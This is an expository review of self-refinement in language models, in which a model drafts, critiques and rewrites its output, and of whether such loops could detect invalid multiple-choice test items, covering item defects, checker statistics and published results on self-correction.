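# Self-refinement in language models and its use for catching invalid test items

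## Test items, their defects, and what a self-check would have to find

In self-refinement, a language model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with no further training. One proposed use is quality control in educational testing. Teachers and testing companies now use language models to write exam questions in bulk, and some of those questions are nonsense, have a wrong answer key or test the wrong thing. If the same model could find and fix the bad ones, reviewing them would cost much less. How plausible this is depends on what can go wrong with a test question and on what a checker, human or machine, would have to know to notice.

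An *item* is a single test question or task, including its answer options and scoring key. An *invalid item* is one for which test-takers' answers give no information about the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure.

### Why a fluent question can be false

A language model is a program that produces text using statistical patterns from a very large body of existing text. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as a chapter of lecture notes with an instruction to write 15 questions about it.

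Fitting those patterns well does not guarantee truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. They use birthdays as an example. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can produce a date in the right format, but 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, but most benchmarks give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know", which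 they think encourages models to keep guessing.

Their proof is also relevant to self-checking. It uses the model as a classifier of valid and invalid statements and shows that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. A model that writes a false date because it cannot tell true dates from false ones seems no better equipped to catch the mistake when it checks its output. Writing multiple-choice items is also awkward for such a model, because each item needs one true answer and several convincing false ones, and the model has to keep track of which is which.

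### From templates to language models

Automatic item generation is older than language models. John Bormuth described it in the 1960s, and the most widely used version works from templates. Tan, Armoush and colleagues (2025), in *A review of automatic item generation techniques leveraging large language models*, trace that version to the measurement researcher Mark Gierl and colleagues. A specialist first sets out a cognitive model, meaning the knowledge and reasoning a problem calls for, and then writes an item model, which is a question with variable slots. A program fills the slots. "A train covers [distance] km in [time] hours; what is its average speed?" yields hundreds of items. The preparation is laborious, but an expert who has checked the template and the rules for filling it has checked most of what the program will produce.

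Language models removed the need for a template. Tan and colleagues reviewed 60 studies from before August 2023 and found few limits on the type, language or subject of the items that models could write. They also describe a later project in which GPT-3.5 produced 12,500 items for high-stakes exams. Automation is attractive because developing a single high-stakes item by hand can cost up to $2,000. But an item with no vetted template behind it needs its own review, and the cost of reviewing has not fallen nearly as fast as the cost of writing. Researchers were slow to address this problem, and only 10 of the 60 studies even contained the word "validity".

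Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, makes the same complaint about personality questionnaires, where models can now write items faster than specialists in psychological measurement can evaluate them. Automatic filters reduce the number of items, but Brooks found that which items remain depends heavily on the filter. When the software that converts each item's wording into numbers was changed, the resulting 40-item forms had a median of only 6 items in common.

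Review fell behind on California's February 2025 bar exam. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the main vendor's questions missed some required legal topics, so the State Bar asked another contractor, ACS Ventures, to cover them, which it did with AI. Panels reviewed the new questions, but a single subject expert had to review all 200 questions across seven areas of law. After the exam, 40 of the 200 were found to have performance problems, such as failing to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. In a table from the same audit, *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026), 13 of the 29 AI-developed questions (45%) had such problems, compared with 16% and 15% of questions from the two other sources. The sample of 29 is small, and these questions were added late to cover missing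 topics, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

### One item, spoiled six ways

Here is an item for a school unit on the circulation of the blood:

> Which chamber of the human heart pumps blood into the aorta?
> (a) left atrium  (b) left ventricle  (c) right atrium  (d) right ventricle

The question text is the *stem*, the correct answer (b) is the *key*, and the other three options are *distractors*. The item is decent by the standards of the *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME). Its options are all of one kind, and a student who knows the material can answer with the options covered, but small changes to the item would make it defective.

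| Defect | Spoiled version | What a checker must know | Likely trace in students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or invented premise | The stem asks about "the lesser aorta", which does not exist | The text, if the wording is garbled; the facts, if it reads well | Sometimes none |
| Wrong key | The scoring key lists (d) | The facts | Strong students "fail" |
| Two defensible answers | "…pumps blood into an artery?" Both ventricles do | The facts | Strong students split |
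| No correct answer | (b) becomes "aortic valve" | The facts | Answers scatter |
| Clue to the key | (b) becomes "left ventricle, which has the thickest muscular wall of the four" | The text alone | Weak students do too well |
| Wrong subject | The item stands unchanged in a test on plants | The syllabus | Success unrelated to the rest of the test |

The invented premise is more worrying than the gibberish, which any reader would catch. "The lesser aorta" is grammatical and sounds like anatomy, so a student who knows the heart will probably guess what the writer meant and choose (b). An item like that could pass through a trial with respectable statistics.

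It is easy to write a second correct answer by accident. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question about which code computes the mean of each column in pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. The options include both `data.mean()` and `data.mean(axis=0)`, which do the same thing because `axis=0` is the default. Nobody could tell this from the wording without knowing the library.

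Covering the options helps checkers as well as students spot an item with no correct answer. Someone who works out "left ventricle" before looking at the list will notice that it is missing, rather than just picking the best of the four options.

Clues that give away the answer take the least subject knowledge to detect. In one example from the NBME manual, the stem ends in "an" and only one of the five options, "asthma attack", fits the grammar. In another, a patient finds the world "unreal" and the key is "derealization". A program can search for many such patterns, though it will also raise false alarms. Words like "always" and "never" often give an option away, but Moore and Diana (2026) point out in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* that they may be proper in a mathematical statement.

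A sound item can still be in the wrong test, and a checker needs the test's plan to reject it. The textbook chapter *Item Review* describes a procedure in which subject experts compare the items with a table of specifications, which lists the content and the level of thinking the test should cover.

Much of the research on automatic checking uses a narrower notion than defect, the *item-writing flaw*, which is a named fault from a published rubric. Moore and Diana use a rubric of 19 flaws. The toolkit they describe handles eight of these, including an overlong correct option and "all of the above", with simple checks of text or format. Of the six defects here, the rubric covers clues and multiple correct answers well, and it catches some incoherent stems under headings such as ambiguity. It omits wrong keys, missing answers, invented facts and questions from the wrong syllabus, so a checker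 could apply it perfectly and still pass an item whose key would mark every well-prepared student wrong.

### What students' answers add

Test developers sum up how students respond to an item in two numbers. *Difficulty* is how able a student must be to have even odds of getting it right, and *discrimination* is how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. The two-parameter logistic model, which dates from 1968, puts both into one formula:

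P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty is b, and its discrimination is a. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

For a realistic value of a, the field study *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) found an average of 1.3 among AI-written questions. Take a = 1.3 and b = 0.5, a slightly hard item. A student one standard deviation above average (θ = 1) has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.65)), or 66%. A student one standard deviation below (θ = −1) has 1/(1 + exp(1.95)), or 12%. Now drop a to 0.3 and keep everything else: the figures become 54% and 39%, and a right answer says little about who gave it. With a = −0.5 they are 44% and 68%, and the weaker student does better. (The 12% is too low for a four-option item, where blind guessing succeeds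 a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version of the model adds a floor for guessing.)

A wrong key tends to produce negative discrimination. NBME uses an older pair of statistics: the percentage of students who answer correctly, and the correlation between success on the item and score on the whole test. In one of its worked examples, only 2% of students chose the keyed option, the correlation was −.21, and 91% of the top quarter chose the same unkeyed option. The key is almost certainly wrong, though an expert should confirm this. In another example, 31% chose the keyed option and 43% chose another option, with the top quarter split almost evenly between the two. That item probably has two right answers. A correlation near zero may mean that the item measures something different from the rest of the test.

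None of this is easy to judge from an item's text. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had language models estimate the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled with the hard items, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than students had found them. The researchers conclude that the wording alone probably does not carry enough information. Experienced developers face the same problem. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, studied 52,759 items from US state tests in English and mathematics, of which the programme had permanently rejected 34%. It rejected only 14% of all items before field testing, the stage at which real students try them out, and another 20% later, though some of the later rejections were for reasons unrelated to the question, such as corrupt data.

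### How to score a checker

Maeda and Lu trained a classifier to predict those rejections from the text of each item and a short critique by a small language model. Its results, rounded to whole items, look like this for a typical hundred:

| | Bad item | Good item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Checker passes it | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of bad items that the checker flags, here 22 of 34, or 65%. *Specificity* is the share of good items that it does not flag, here 53 of 66, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 22 of 35, or 63%.

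Precision depends heavily on the proportion of items that are bad. If the same checker reviews a batch with only 10 bad items in a hundred, its precision falls to about 27%, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. Here the checker and the programme's own verdicts agree on 22 + 53 = 75 items. Two raters who flagged 35% and 34% of items at random would agree on about 55 (.35 × .34 + .65 × .66 = .548). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (.75 − .548)/(1 − .548), or .45. A checker that passed every item would agree with the verdicts on 66 items, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be 0.

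Lowering a checker's threshold for flagging catches more bad items but also discards more good ones. At a lower threshold, Maeda and Lu's classifier reached a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .42. In the same hundred items, it would now flag 31 of the 34 bad ones, along with 38 good ones. Of the 31 items left, 3 would be bad, or about a tenth, compared with 12 of 65 before. Discarding so many good items is very wasteful at $2,000 an item, but Maeda and Lu argue that it is worthwhile when a model can write replacements for almost nothing. A lower threshold does not help with defects the checker lacks the information to detect. For example, their classifier was not given the answer keys, so it had no direct way to catch a wrong one.

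### Flaws found, items improved, tests improved

Suppose a model flags the heart item with the overlong key. Researchers can judge how well it detects defects by comparing its flags with experts' verdicts, using figures like those above. If the model then cuts the key back to "left ventricle", reviewers should compare the two versions, without knowing which is the original, to judge whether the item has improved. They should also look for new faults introduced by the rewrite. Finding out whether the test measures students' knowledge any better requires scores from students who take it.

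Moore and Diana insist on keeping these claims separate because success at one does not establish success at the next. For example, if the clue is removed, fewer students will answer correctly, so the item may look worse to anyone watching the pass rate, even though a correct answer is now better evidence of what a student knows. They propose giving the original and repaired versions to different groups of students, with some shared items to place both groups on the same scale.

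## The loop of drafting, criticising and rewriting

Criticising a test item and then repairing it is one use of a general procedure, whose best-known form comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). In that version, a single language model drafts an output, criticises it and rewrites it. Only the prompt changes between steps, so anyone who can prompt a model can run the loop.

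### Earlier loops

Language models criticised and revised their own work before 2023, but they were trained to do it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewrite adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. Large models improved their own summaries this way, but small ones did not. Rewriting with a critique worked better than rewriting without one when the researchers sampled several critiques and picked out the good ones.

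In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model at Anthropic criticise its answers against written principles. In their worked example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. Asked next what is harmful about that answer, the model identifies the invasion of privacy, then writes a new answer advising against hacking. Bai and colleagues repeated this with randomly drawn principles and trained the model on the final versions. They found that criticising first produced less harmful answers than revising directly.

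Self-Refine keeps the critique and the revision but drops the training. *Reflexion* (2023), which appeared at about the same time, describes a loop that starts from a signal outside the model, such as a failed attempt at a task. The model writes a note based on that signal, and the note is added to the prompt for the next attempt. In Self-Refine, the model relies only on its own assessment of the draft. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this circularity the main challenge for self-critique in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*.

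### Three prompts and a stopping rule

Let x be the task, M the model, and ‖ the joining of pieces of text end to end. The loop has three steps:

1. Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
2. Critique: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)
3. Revision: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

y_t is draft number t, counting from zero, and fb_t is the critique of that draft, which Madaan and colleagues call "feedback". The three p's are prompts, each containing a few worked examples. The drafting prompt pairs inputs with outputs, the critique prompt adds a critique to each pair, and the revision prompt also adds an improved output. The loop needs no training data, but the researchers wrote many of these examples by hand, so it contains some human guidance about what a good critique looks like.

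The critic receives only the task and the latest draft, while the editor also receives every earlier draft and critique so that it can avoid repeating a mistake.

After each critique and before any rewriting, the program running the loop applies a stopping rule, stop(fb_t, t), where fb_t is the critique and t is the round number. The loop ends and returns the latest draft if t has reached a set limit or the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. A mistaken approval is therefore worse than a vague complaint, because it ends the loop before a rewrite can fix the error or a later critique can catch it.

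The latest draft is not always the best. In one run, the model scored four successive acronyms at 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, as the scores for pronunciation and spelling rose and fell. For acronyms and dialogue, Madaan and colleagues therefore kept the highest-scoring draft. In dialogue they excluded the first draft, so a good first answer could not be selected.

### What a useful critique looks like

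Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques to be *specific*, meaning they point to particular words or lines in the draft, and *actionable*, meaning they name a change that would probably help. In one of their examples, a short program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique identifies this brute-force approach as the problem, which is specific, and recommends the formula N(N+1)/2, which is actionable. The revised program uses the formula, which for N = 1,000,000 replaces about a million additions with three operations. A comment like "Improve the efficiency of the code" would leave the model to find both the problem and the solution.

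That example takes only one round. A two-round example comes from constrained generation, a task in which the model must write a sensible sentence using every word on a list, in this case *animal, catch, horse, lasso, ride*.

| Draft | Missing words, according to the critique | Does it make sense, according to the critique? |
|---|---|---|
| The horse catches the lasso and rides on it. | animal | No, a horse cannot do this |
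| The cowboy catches a horse with a lasso and rides on it. | animal | Yes |
| The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it. | none | Yes |

The first rewrite fixes the sense but still leaves out the word "animal". The second barely changes the sentence and doesn't add the word, but the critique no longer mentions the omission, so the loop stops. The researchers, not a model, prepared this example to show the model how to do the task.

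Their revision prompt for acronyms has a similar error. It presents "CSCLE" as an improvement on "CSCE", with a total score three points higher. The whole increase comes from the score for being well known, which rises from 2 to 5 out of 5, even though the prompt describes both acronyms as not well known. A model that imitated this example would raise its scores without improving the acronym.

### Seven tasks in 2023

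The main experiment used three OpenAI models that were among the strongest of the time: GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues ran the loop for at most four rounds on seven tasks, and compared the result with a single ordinary answer from the same model. These are the figures for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure (%) | Single answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
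| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | Comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with apt names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation, 20–30 words | Outputs using every word | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Some rows report head-to-head contests, and others report ordinary success rates. For dialogue, a judge saw both replies and picked the better one, so the two figures add up to 100. In the sentiment and acronym rows, they add up to less because some contests were ties. If the loop had made no difference to the dialogue replies, each side would have won about half the time. The revised replies won by roughly three to one, which is impressive, but the 49-point gap does not mean that GPT-4 succeeded at 49% more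 conversations. The average gain of about 20 points that Madaan and colleagues report mixes contest results with success rates.

In constrained generation, the success rate rose by 30 percentage points, but a later reanalysis attributes much of that gain to an unclear first prompt. In mathematics, the gain was about three problems out of 1,319, well within the margin of error.

GPT-4 had little room to improve on these problems, but GPT-3.5 had plenty and its score still stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%, probably because its critique in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. The prompt hardly encouraged this, since its worked example starts by stating that the code contains an error.

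That 94% limits ChatGPT's sensitivity as a checker. About 25% of its first answers were wrong, but it criticised only 6% of all its first answers. Even if all the answers it criticised were wrong, it would have caught only 6/25, or 24%, of its errors. When the researchers used the known answers to send back only wrong solutions for revision, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, so it could repair some of its errors once something else had found them.

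Self-Refine seems to work well when a draft's faults are visible in the text. A critic can check a sentence against a list of required words, identify a dull reply, or spot six nested loops in a slow program. To find a wrong step in a solution that reads smoothly, it has to redo the mathematics correctly. Test items can have both kinds of fault. In the heart item from the previous section, an overlong key is visible in the text, like a missing word, while a wrong key is more like a wrong answer in mathematics.

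The different measures could explain some of this pattern, since the dialogue result depends on a judge's preferences and the mathematics result on an answer key. But a judge's preferences cannot explain all of it, because the gain in code speed was measured objectively.

### How much the critique contributes

A model might improve a draft just by getting another try at it. To test this, Madaan and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with vaguer critiques and with none, using ChatGPT for the code and sentiment tasks and GPT-3.5 for the acronym task.

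| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The order is the same every time, but only the sentiment result is clear-cut. The margins of error in the main experiment were about 3.5 points for code and 8 for acronyms, so the advantage of a specific critique over a generic one could be due to chance in both cases.

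The failures provide better evidence that the critique matters. The researchers read 35 successful and 35 unsuccessful runs on code and mathematics. In 33% of the failures the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. In only 6% did the model apply a good suggestion incorrectly. The revision step also tolerated some errors in the critique, as a third of the successes followed one that was partly wrong.

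"Self-Refine" also tested whether the loop helped only because it produced more attempts. ChatGPT wrote four independent answers to each task, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four.

The loop requires a sufficiently capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote reasonable first drafts but often could not produce a critique in the required format. Even when given a ready-made critique, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation.

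Later rounds add less. Averaged over the three main models, the share of programs made faster went from 22.0% to 27.0% after one round, then to 27.9% and 28.8%. Constrained generation went from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7%. (The matching figures for sentiment start at 33.9%, which is hard to square with first-draft scores of 4% to 11% in the main results.)

### Who judged the drafts

Four of the seven results depend on a language model's judgement. Madaan and colleagues say the judge was GPT-4, but in their appendix on dialogue they name text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Where GPT-4 judged its own drafts, the same model wrote the text, criticised it, revised it and chose the better version.

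Length is a more plausible explanation for the result than a model's general preference for its own writing, since both candidates came from the same model. Earlier research had found that model judges favour long answers, and Madaan and colleagues describe the refined replies as generally more elaborate. The criteria also overlap. The judge of acronyms had to consider pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation, and the critic had scored the drafts on the same four points, so the loop was in effect revising drafts to meet the judge's criteria.

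The sentiment task shows how much a preference can differ from the stated goal. A separate program classified GPT-3.5's single answers as having the right sentiment 100% of the time when the target was positive and 92% when it was negative, so there was almost nothing left to fix. With Self-Refine, the figures were 100% and 93.6%. But the judge had to choose the review with the more extreme sentiment and the more exciting language, and the critiques repeatedly included requests for more of both.

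In 100 conversations with GPT-4, human judges preferred the refined reply in 54 and the single answer in 16, and rated the two equal in the other 30. These judgements were blind, but in the main human evaluation the judges were the researchers themselves. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. That is good enough to tell which method wins more often, but unreliable for judging any one draft, as quality control requires.

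In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model's evaluation of its own output guides its revisions. They had GPT-4 translate a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 reversed the meaning, writing that healthy rats had developed diabetes. Over two revisions it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it did not correct the error. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, GPT-4 scored its three versions −11, −10 and 0. A human rater gave them −11, −12 and −11.

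On a sample of 50 Yoruba translations, GPT-4's scores were 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 points too high after ten rounds, while the human rater saw no measurable improvement. Part of this rise came from the loop's design, which accepted a revision only if GPT-4 scored it higher than the previous version and so favoured revisions that GPT-4 overrated. Any loop that keeps the draft with the best self-assigned score runs the same risk.

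### When to stop

The usual stopping rule is still a fixed number of rounds, according to Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*. They worked out a better one for cases where each draft has a trustworthy score. Suppose that a draft with score x, between 0 and 1, is worth βx, that each round costs c, and that the loop always keeps the best draft so far. Another round then pays for itself if

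β × (expected gain in score) > c

In their data, the expected gain from another round shrank as the score rose. They prove that when this holds, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score reaches a fixed threshold, whatever the round. If a perfect program is worth $1 and a round costs one cent, which is about what they measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, the loop should stop once the next round would add less than 0.01 to the score on average.

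Hammar and colleagues tried this on programming tasks with three small commercial models. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily. On 50 new tasks, stopping at the threshold beat every fixed limit from one to six rounds. But the scores came from running each program against a set of tests. A newly written exam question has none, and a score from the model itself could rise as GPT-4's marks for its own translations did.

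Another option is to stop when the text stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They counted a text as settled when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of its characters and less than 3% of its length. Every abstract settled, after 2.4 revisions on average at the model's default setting. This rule takes little compute and needs no score, but it detects only that the model has stopped making significant changes. An invalid question, such as one about "the lesser aorta", could settle just as quickly as a sound one.

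Too many rounds of revision can make the output worse as well as waste money. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports tests of small code-writing models that had to keep revising even when their programs already worked. One model that refined its own code broke 7 more programs than it fixed in the first round, and 10 more in the second. Stopping once a program was correct prevented this, but that requires a way to tell whether the program is correct.

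The model can also determine when to stop revising. Developers now train "reasoning" models to do this, and to check their work, before they give an answer. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal scaling. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. After each answer, the model could stop or revise, for up to five turns. An answer passed only if it met every point on a checklist, which averaged about ten points.

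Most models stopped around the third or fourth turn. Between the first turn and the fifth, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final pass rate, at 31.3%.

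## What happens when a model must find its own errors

GPT-5 gained less than two points over five turns. It may have left nearly every answer alone, or it may have corrected many wrong answers and spoiled almost as many right ones. The difference matters for exam questions because a model that ruins good items while fixing bad ones creates new work for whoever checks the result.

### Repairs against damage

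Suppose that a share p of a model's first drafts is right. When the model revises all of them, it repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones. Its accuracy is then

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

so revision helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than ph.

This condition is hard to meet when the first drafts are good. If 95.5% of them are right (p = 0.955), repairing every error adds 4.5 points, but spoiling 4.7% of the right answers (0.045/0.955) cancels that gain. If the model repairs only 30% of its errors, spoiling 1.4% of its right answers is enough to cancel the gain.

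Self-refinement may have more room to improve test items. If a third of the items are bad, as in Maeda and Lu's state tests, a model that edits its own items ends up with more good ones when it repairs bad items at more than twice the rate at which it spoils good ones. If one item in ten is bad, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the spoiling rate.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and spoiled answers for 29 open models. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

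| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 381 (35.0%) | 44 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 122 (35.0%) | 159 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its errors as the smaller one and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because so many of its initial answers were right.

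### GPT-4 in 2023

Much of the doubt about self-correction goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines *intrinsic self-correction* as self-refinement without outside information about whether the draft is right. The researchers had models answer a question, then review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds.

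GPT-4 scored 95.5% on 200 problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Madaan and colleagues had also used. Its score fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 178, so GPT-4 must have changed at least 13 of the 191 (6.8%) to wrong ones. Only 9 of its original answers were wrong, so correcting all of them could not have made up for that loss.

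Other models did worse. Llama-2's score fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same kind of problem. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test look relevant enough that asking the model to find problems led it to pick another option. The wording of the request also made a difference. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its mathematics score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one problem in 200.

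They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. A model could even reach the right answer after a bad critique. In one problem, a woman has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. In its critique, it said the error was the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the question had given. It then redid the calculation and got the right answer, $24.

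### Why earlier results looked better

Several earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues found that some of these experiments, including those in *Reflexion*, used the true answers to decide when to stop, although someone who already has those answers has little reason to ask the model. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can't go on to replace it with a wrong one, so h is zero by design. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the loop used the true answers, but fell to 89.0% when it didn't.

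On a multiple-choice test, the stopping rule also reveals part of the answer, since another round means the last choice was wrong. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% under this rule. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two random guesses among the untried options would have raised the score to about 88%.

Huang and colleagues also objected to weak first prompts. In Madaan and colleagues' constrained generation task, the first prompt did not clearly ask for every word on a given list, but the critique prompt had the model look for missing words. Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5 and scored how well the outputs covered the list. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added one sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction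 lowered the score to 75.1%.

Part of Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point gain may also come from a weak first attempt. It initially scored 17.4%, far below the 75.9% that GPT-3.5 reached on the same problems in 2023. Someone testing a refinement loop for exam questions could inflate the gain in the same way by telling the critic, but not the writer, that each item must have exactly one correct answer.

Their remaining objection was that self-correction calls the model several times, while the experimenters often compared it with a method that made fewer calls.

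### More attempts at the same price

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that using seven times as much computation tends to help whatever the model does with it. It is therefore fairer to compare Self-Refine with seven independent attempts than with one. In this method, called *self-consistency* or majority voting, a program picks the most common answer from the attempts.

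Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K and voting solved 88.2%. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than repeated sampling with equal compute. The models tested were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for large ones.

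Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Refining Over Resampling*. They generated eight solutions to each problem with a small open model, put every solution through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and chose an answer by vote. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrefined solutions. Three other models gained between 2.6 and 6.6 points.

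But each refined solution took 13 calls to the model, so the method made 104 calls per problem, compared with 8 for plain voting. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions, not the total computation. When they ran the loop without the critique, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%. So about 26 of the 29 extra points came from working through the problem again, and only about 2 from criticising the solution first.

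*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes a more efficient loop, which stops refining a solution once further rounds would change nothing and uses the saved computation for new solutions. At equal computation, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks. This is a respectable result for refinement, but not a reason to prefer it to majority voting.

Voting is also limited in test development because it relies on matching answers. A program can count identical answers to a mathematics problem, but eight differently worded questions about the heart have no majority. These comparisons are therefore more relevant to checking an item's key than to improving its wording.

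### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction could fail because the model can't find its errors or because it can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple puzzles, such as putting words in alphabetical order or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the five kinds of puzzle, and a program did so for the fifth. In one solution, PaLM 2 is sorting four words and drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

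The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right about 53% of the solutions, either naming the exact faulty step or correctly reporting that there was no mistake. PaLM 2, checking its own work, was right about 25% at best. When the models checked every step separately, they flagged more sound solutions as faulty, probably because each check is another chance for a false alarm. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows that models can also miss errors in their own text that they catch when the same errors come from elsewhere.

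Next, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was and had it redo the solution from that step. PaLM 2 corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. It also changed up to 11% of its right answers, some of which rested on a faulty step, to wrong ones. Redoing the solution from a random step corrected fewer wrong answers in every puzzle, between 5% and 22%. The figures for right answers that became wrong are rough, because most puzzles had only 45 right answers in the sample.

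Even when a model knows where the error is, revision can lower accuracy if most first drafts are already right. On the puzzle about swapped objects, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right ones wrong. At those rates, a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but a starting accuracy of 99% would fall to 92.8%.

Lee and colleagues found the same gap between finding and fixing in the leading models of 2025. In some of their *RefineBench* trials, the researchers gave the model either the whole checklist used to score its answers or, after each turn, the points that its latest answer had failed. These are the pass rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

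| Help given | First answer | Fifth answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The failed points | 29.5% | 94.7% |

Claude Opus 4.1 gained only 2.1 points when it had to find its own errors, but rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when it was told which checklist items it had failed. When models were shown only half of the checklist, they fixed the problems they had been told about but still struggled with the rest.

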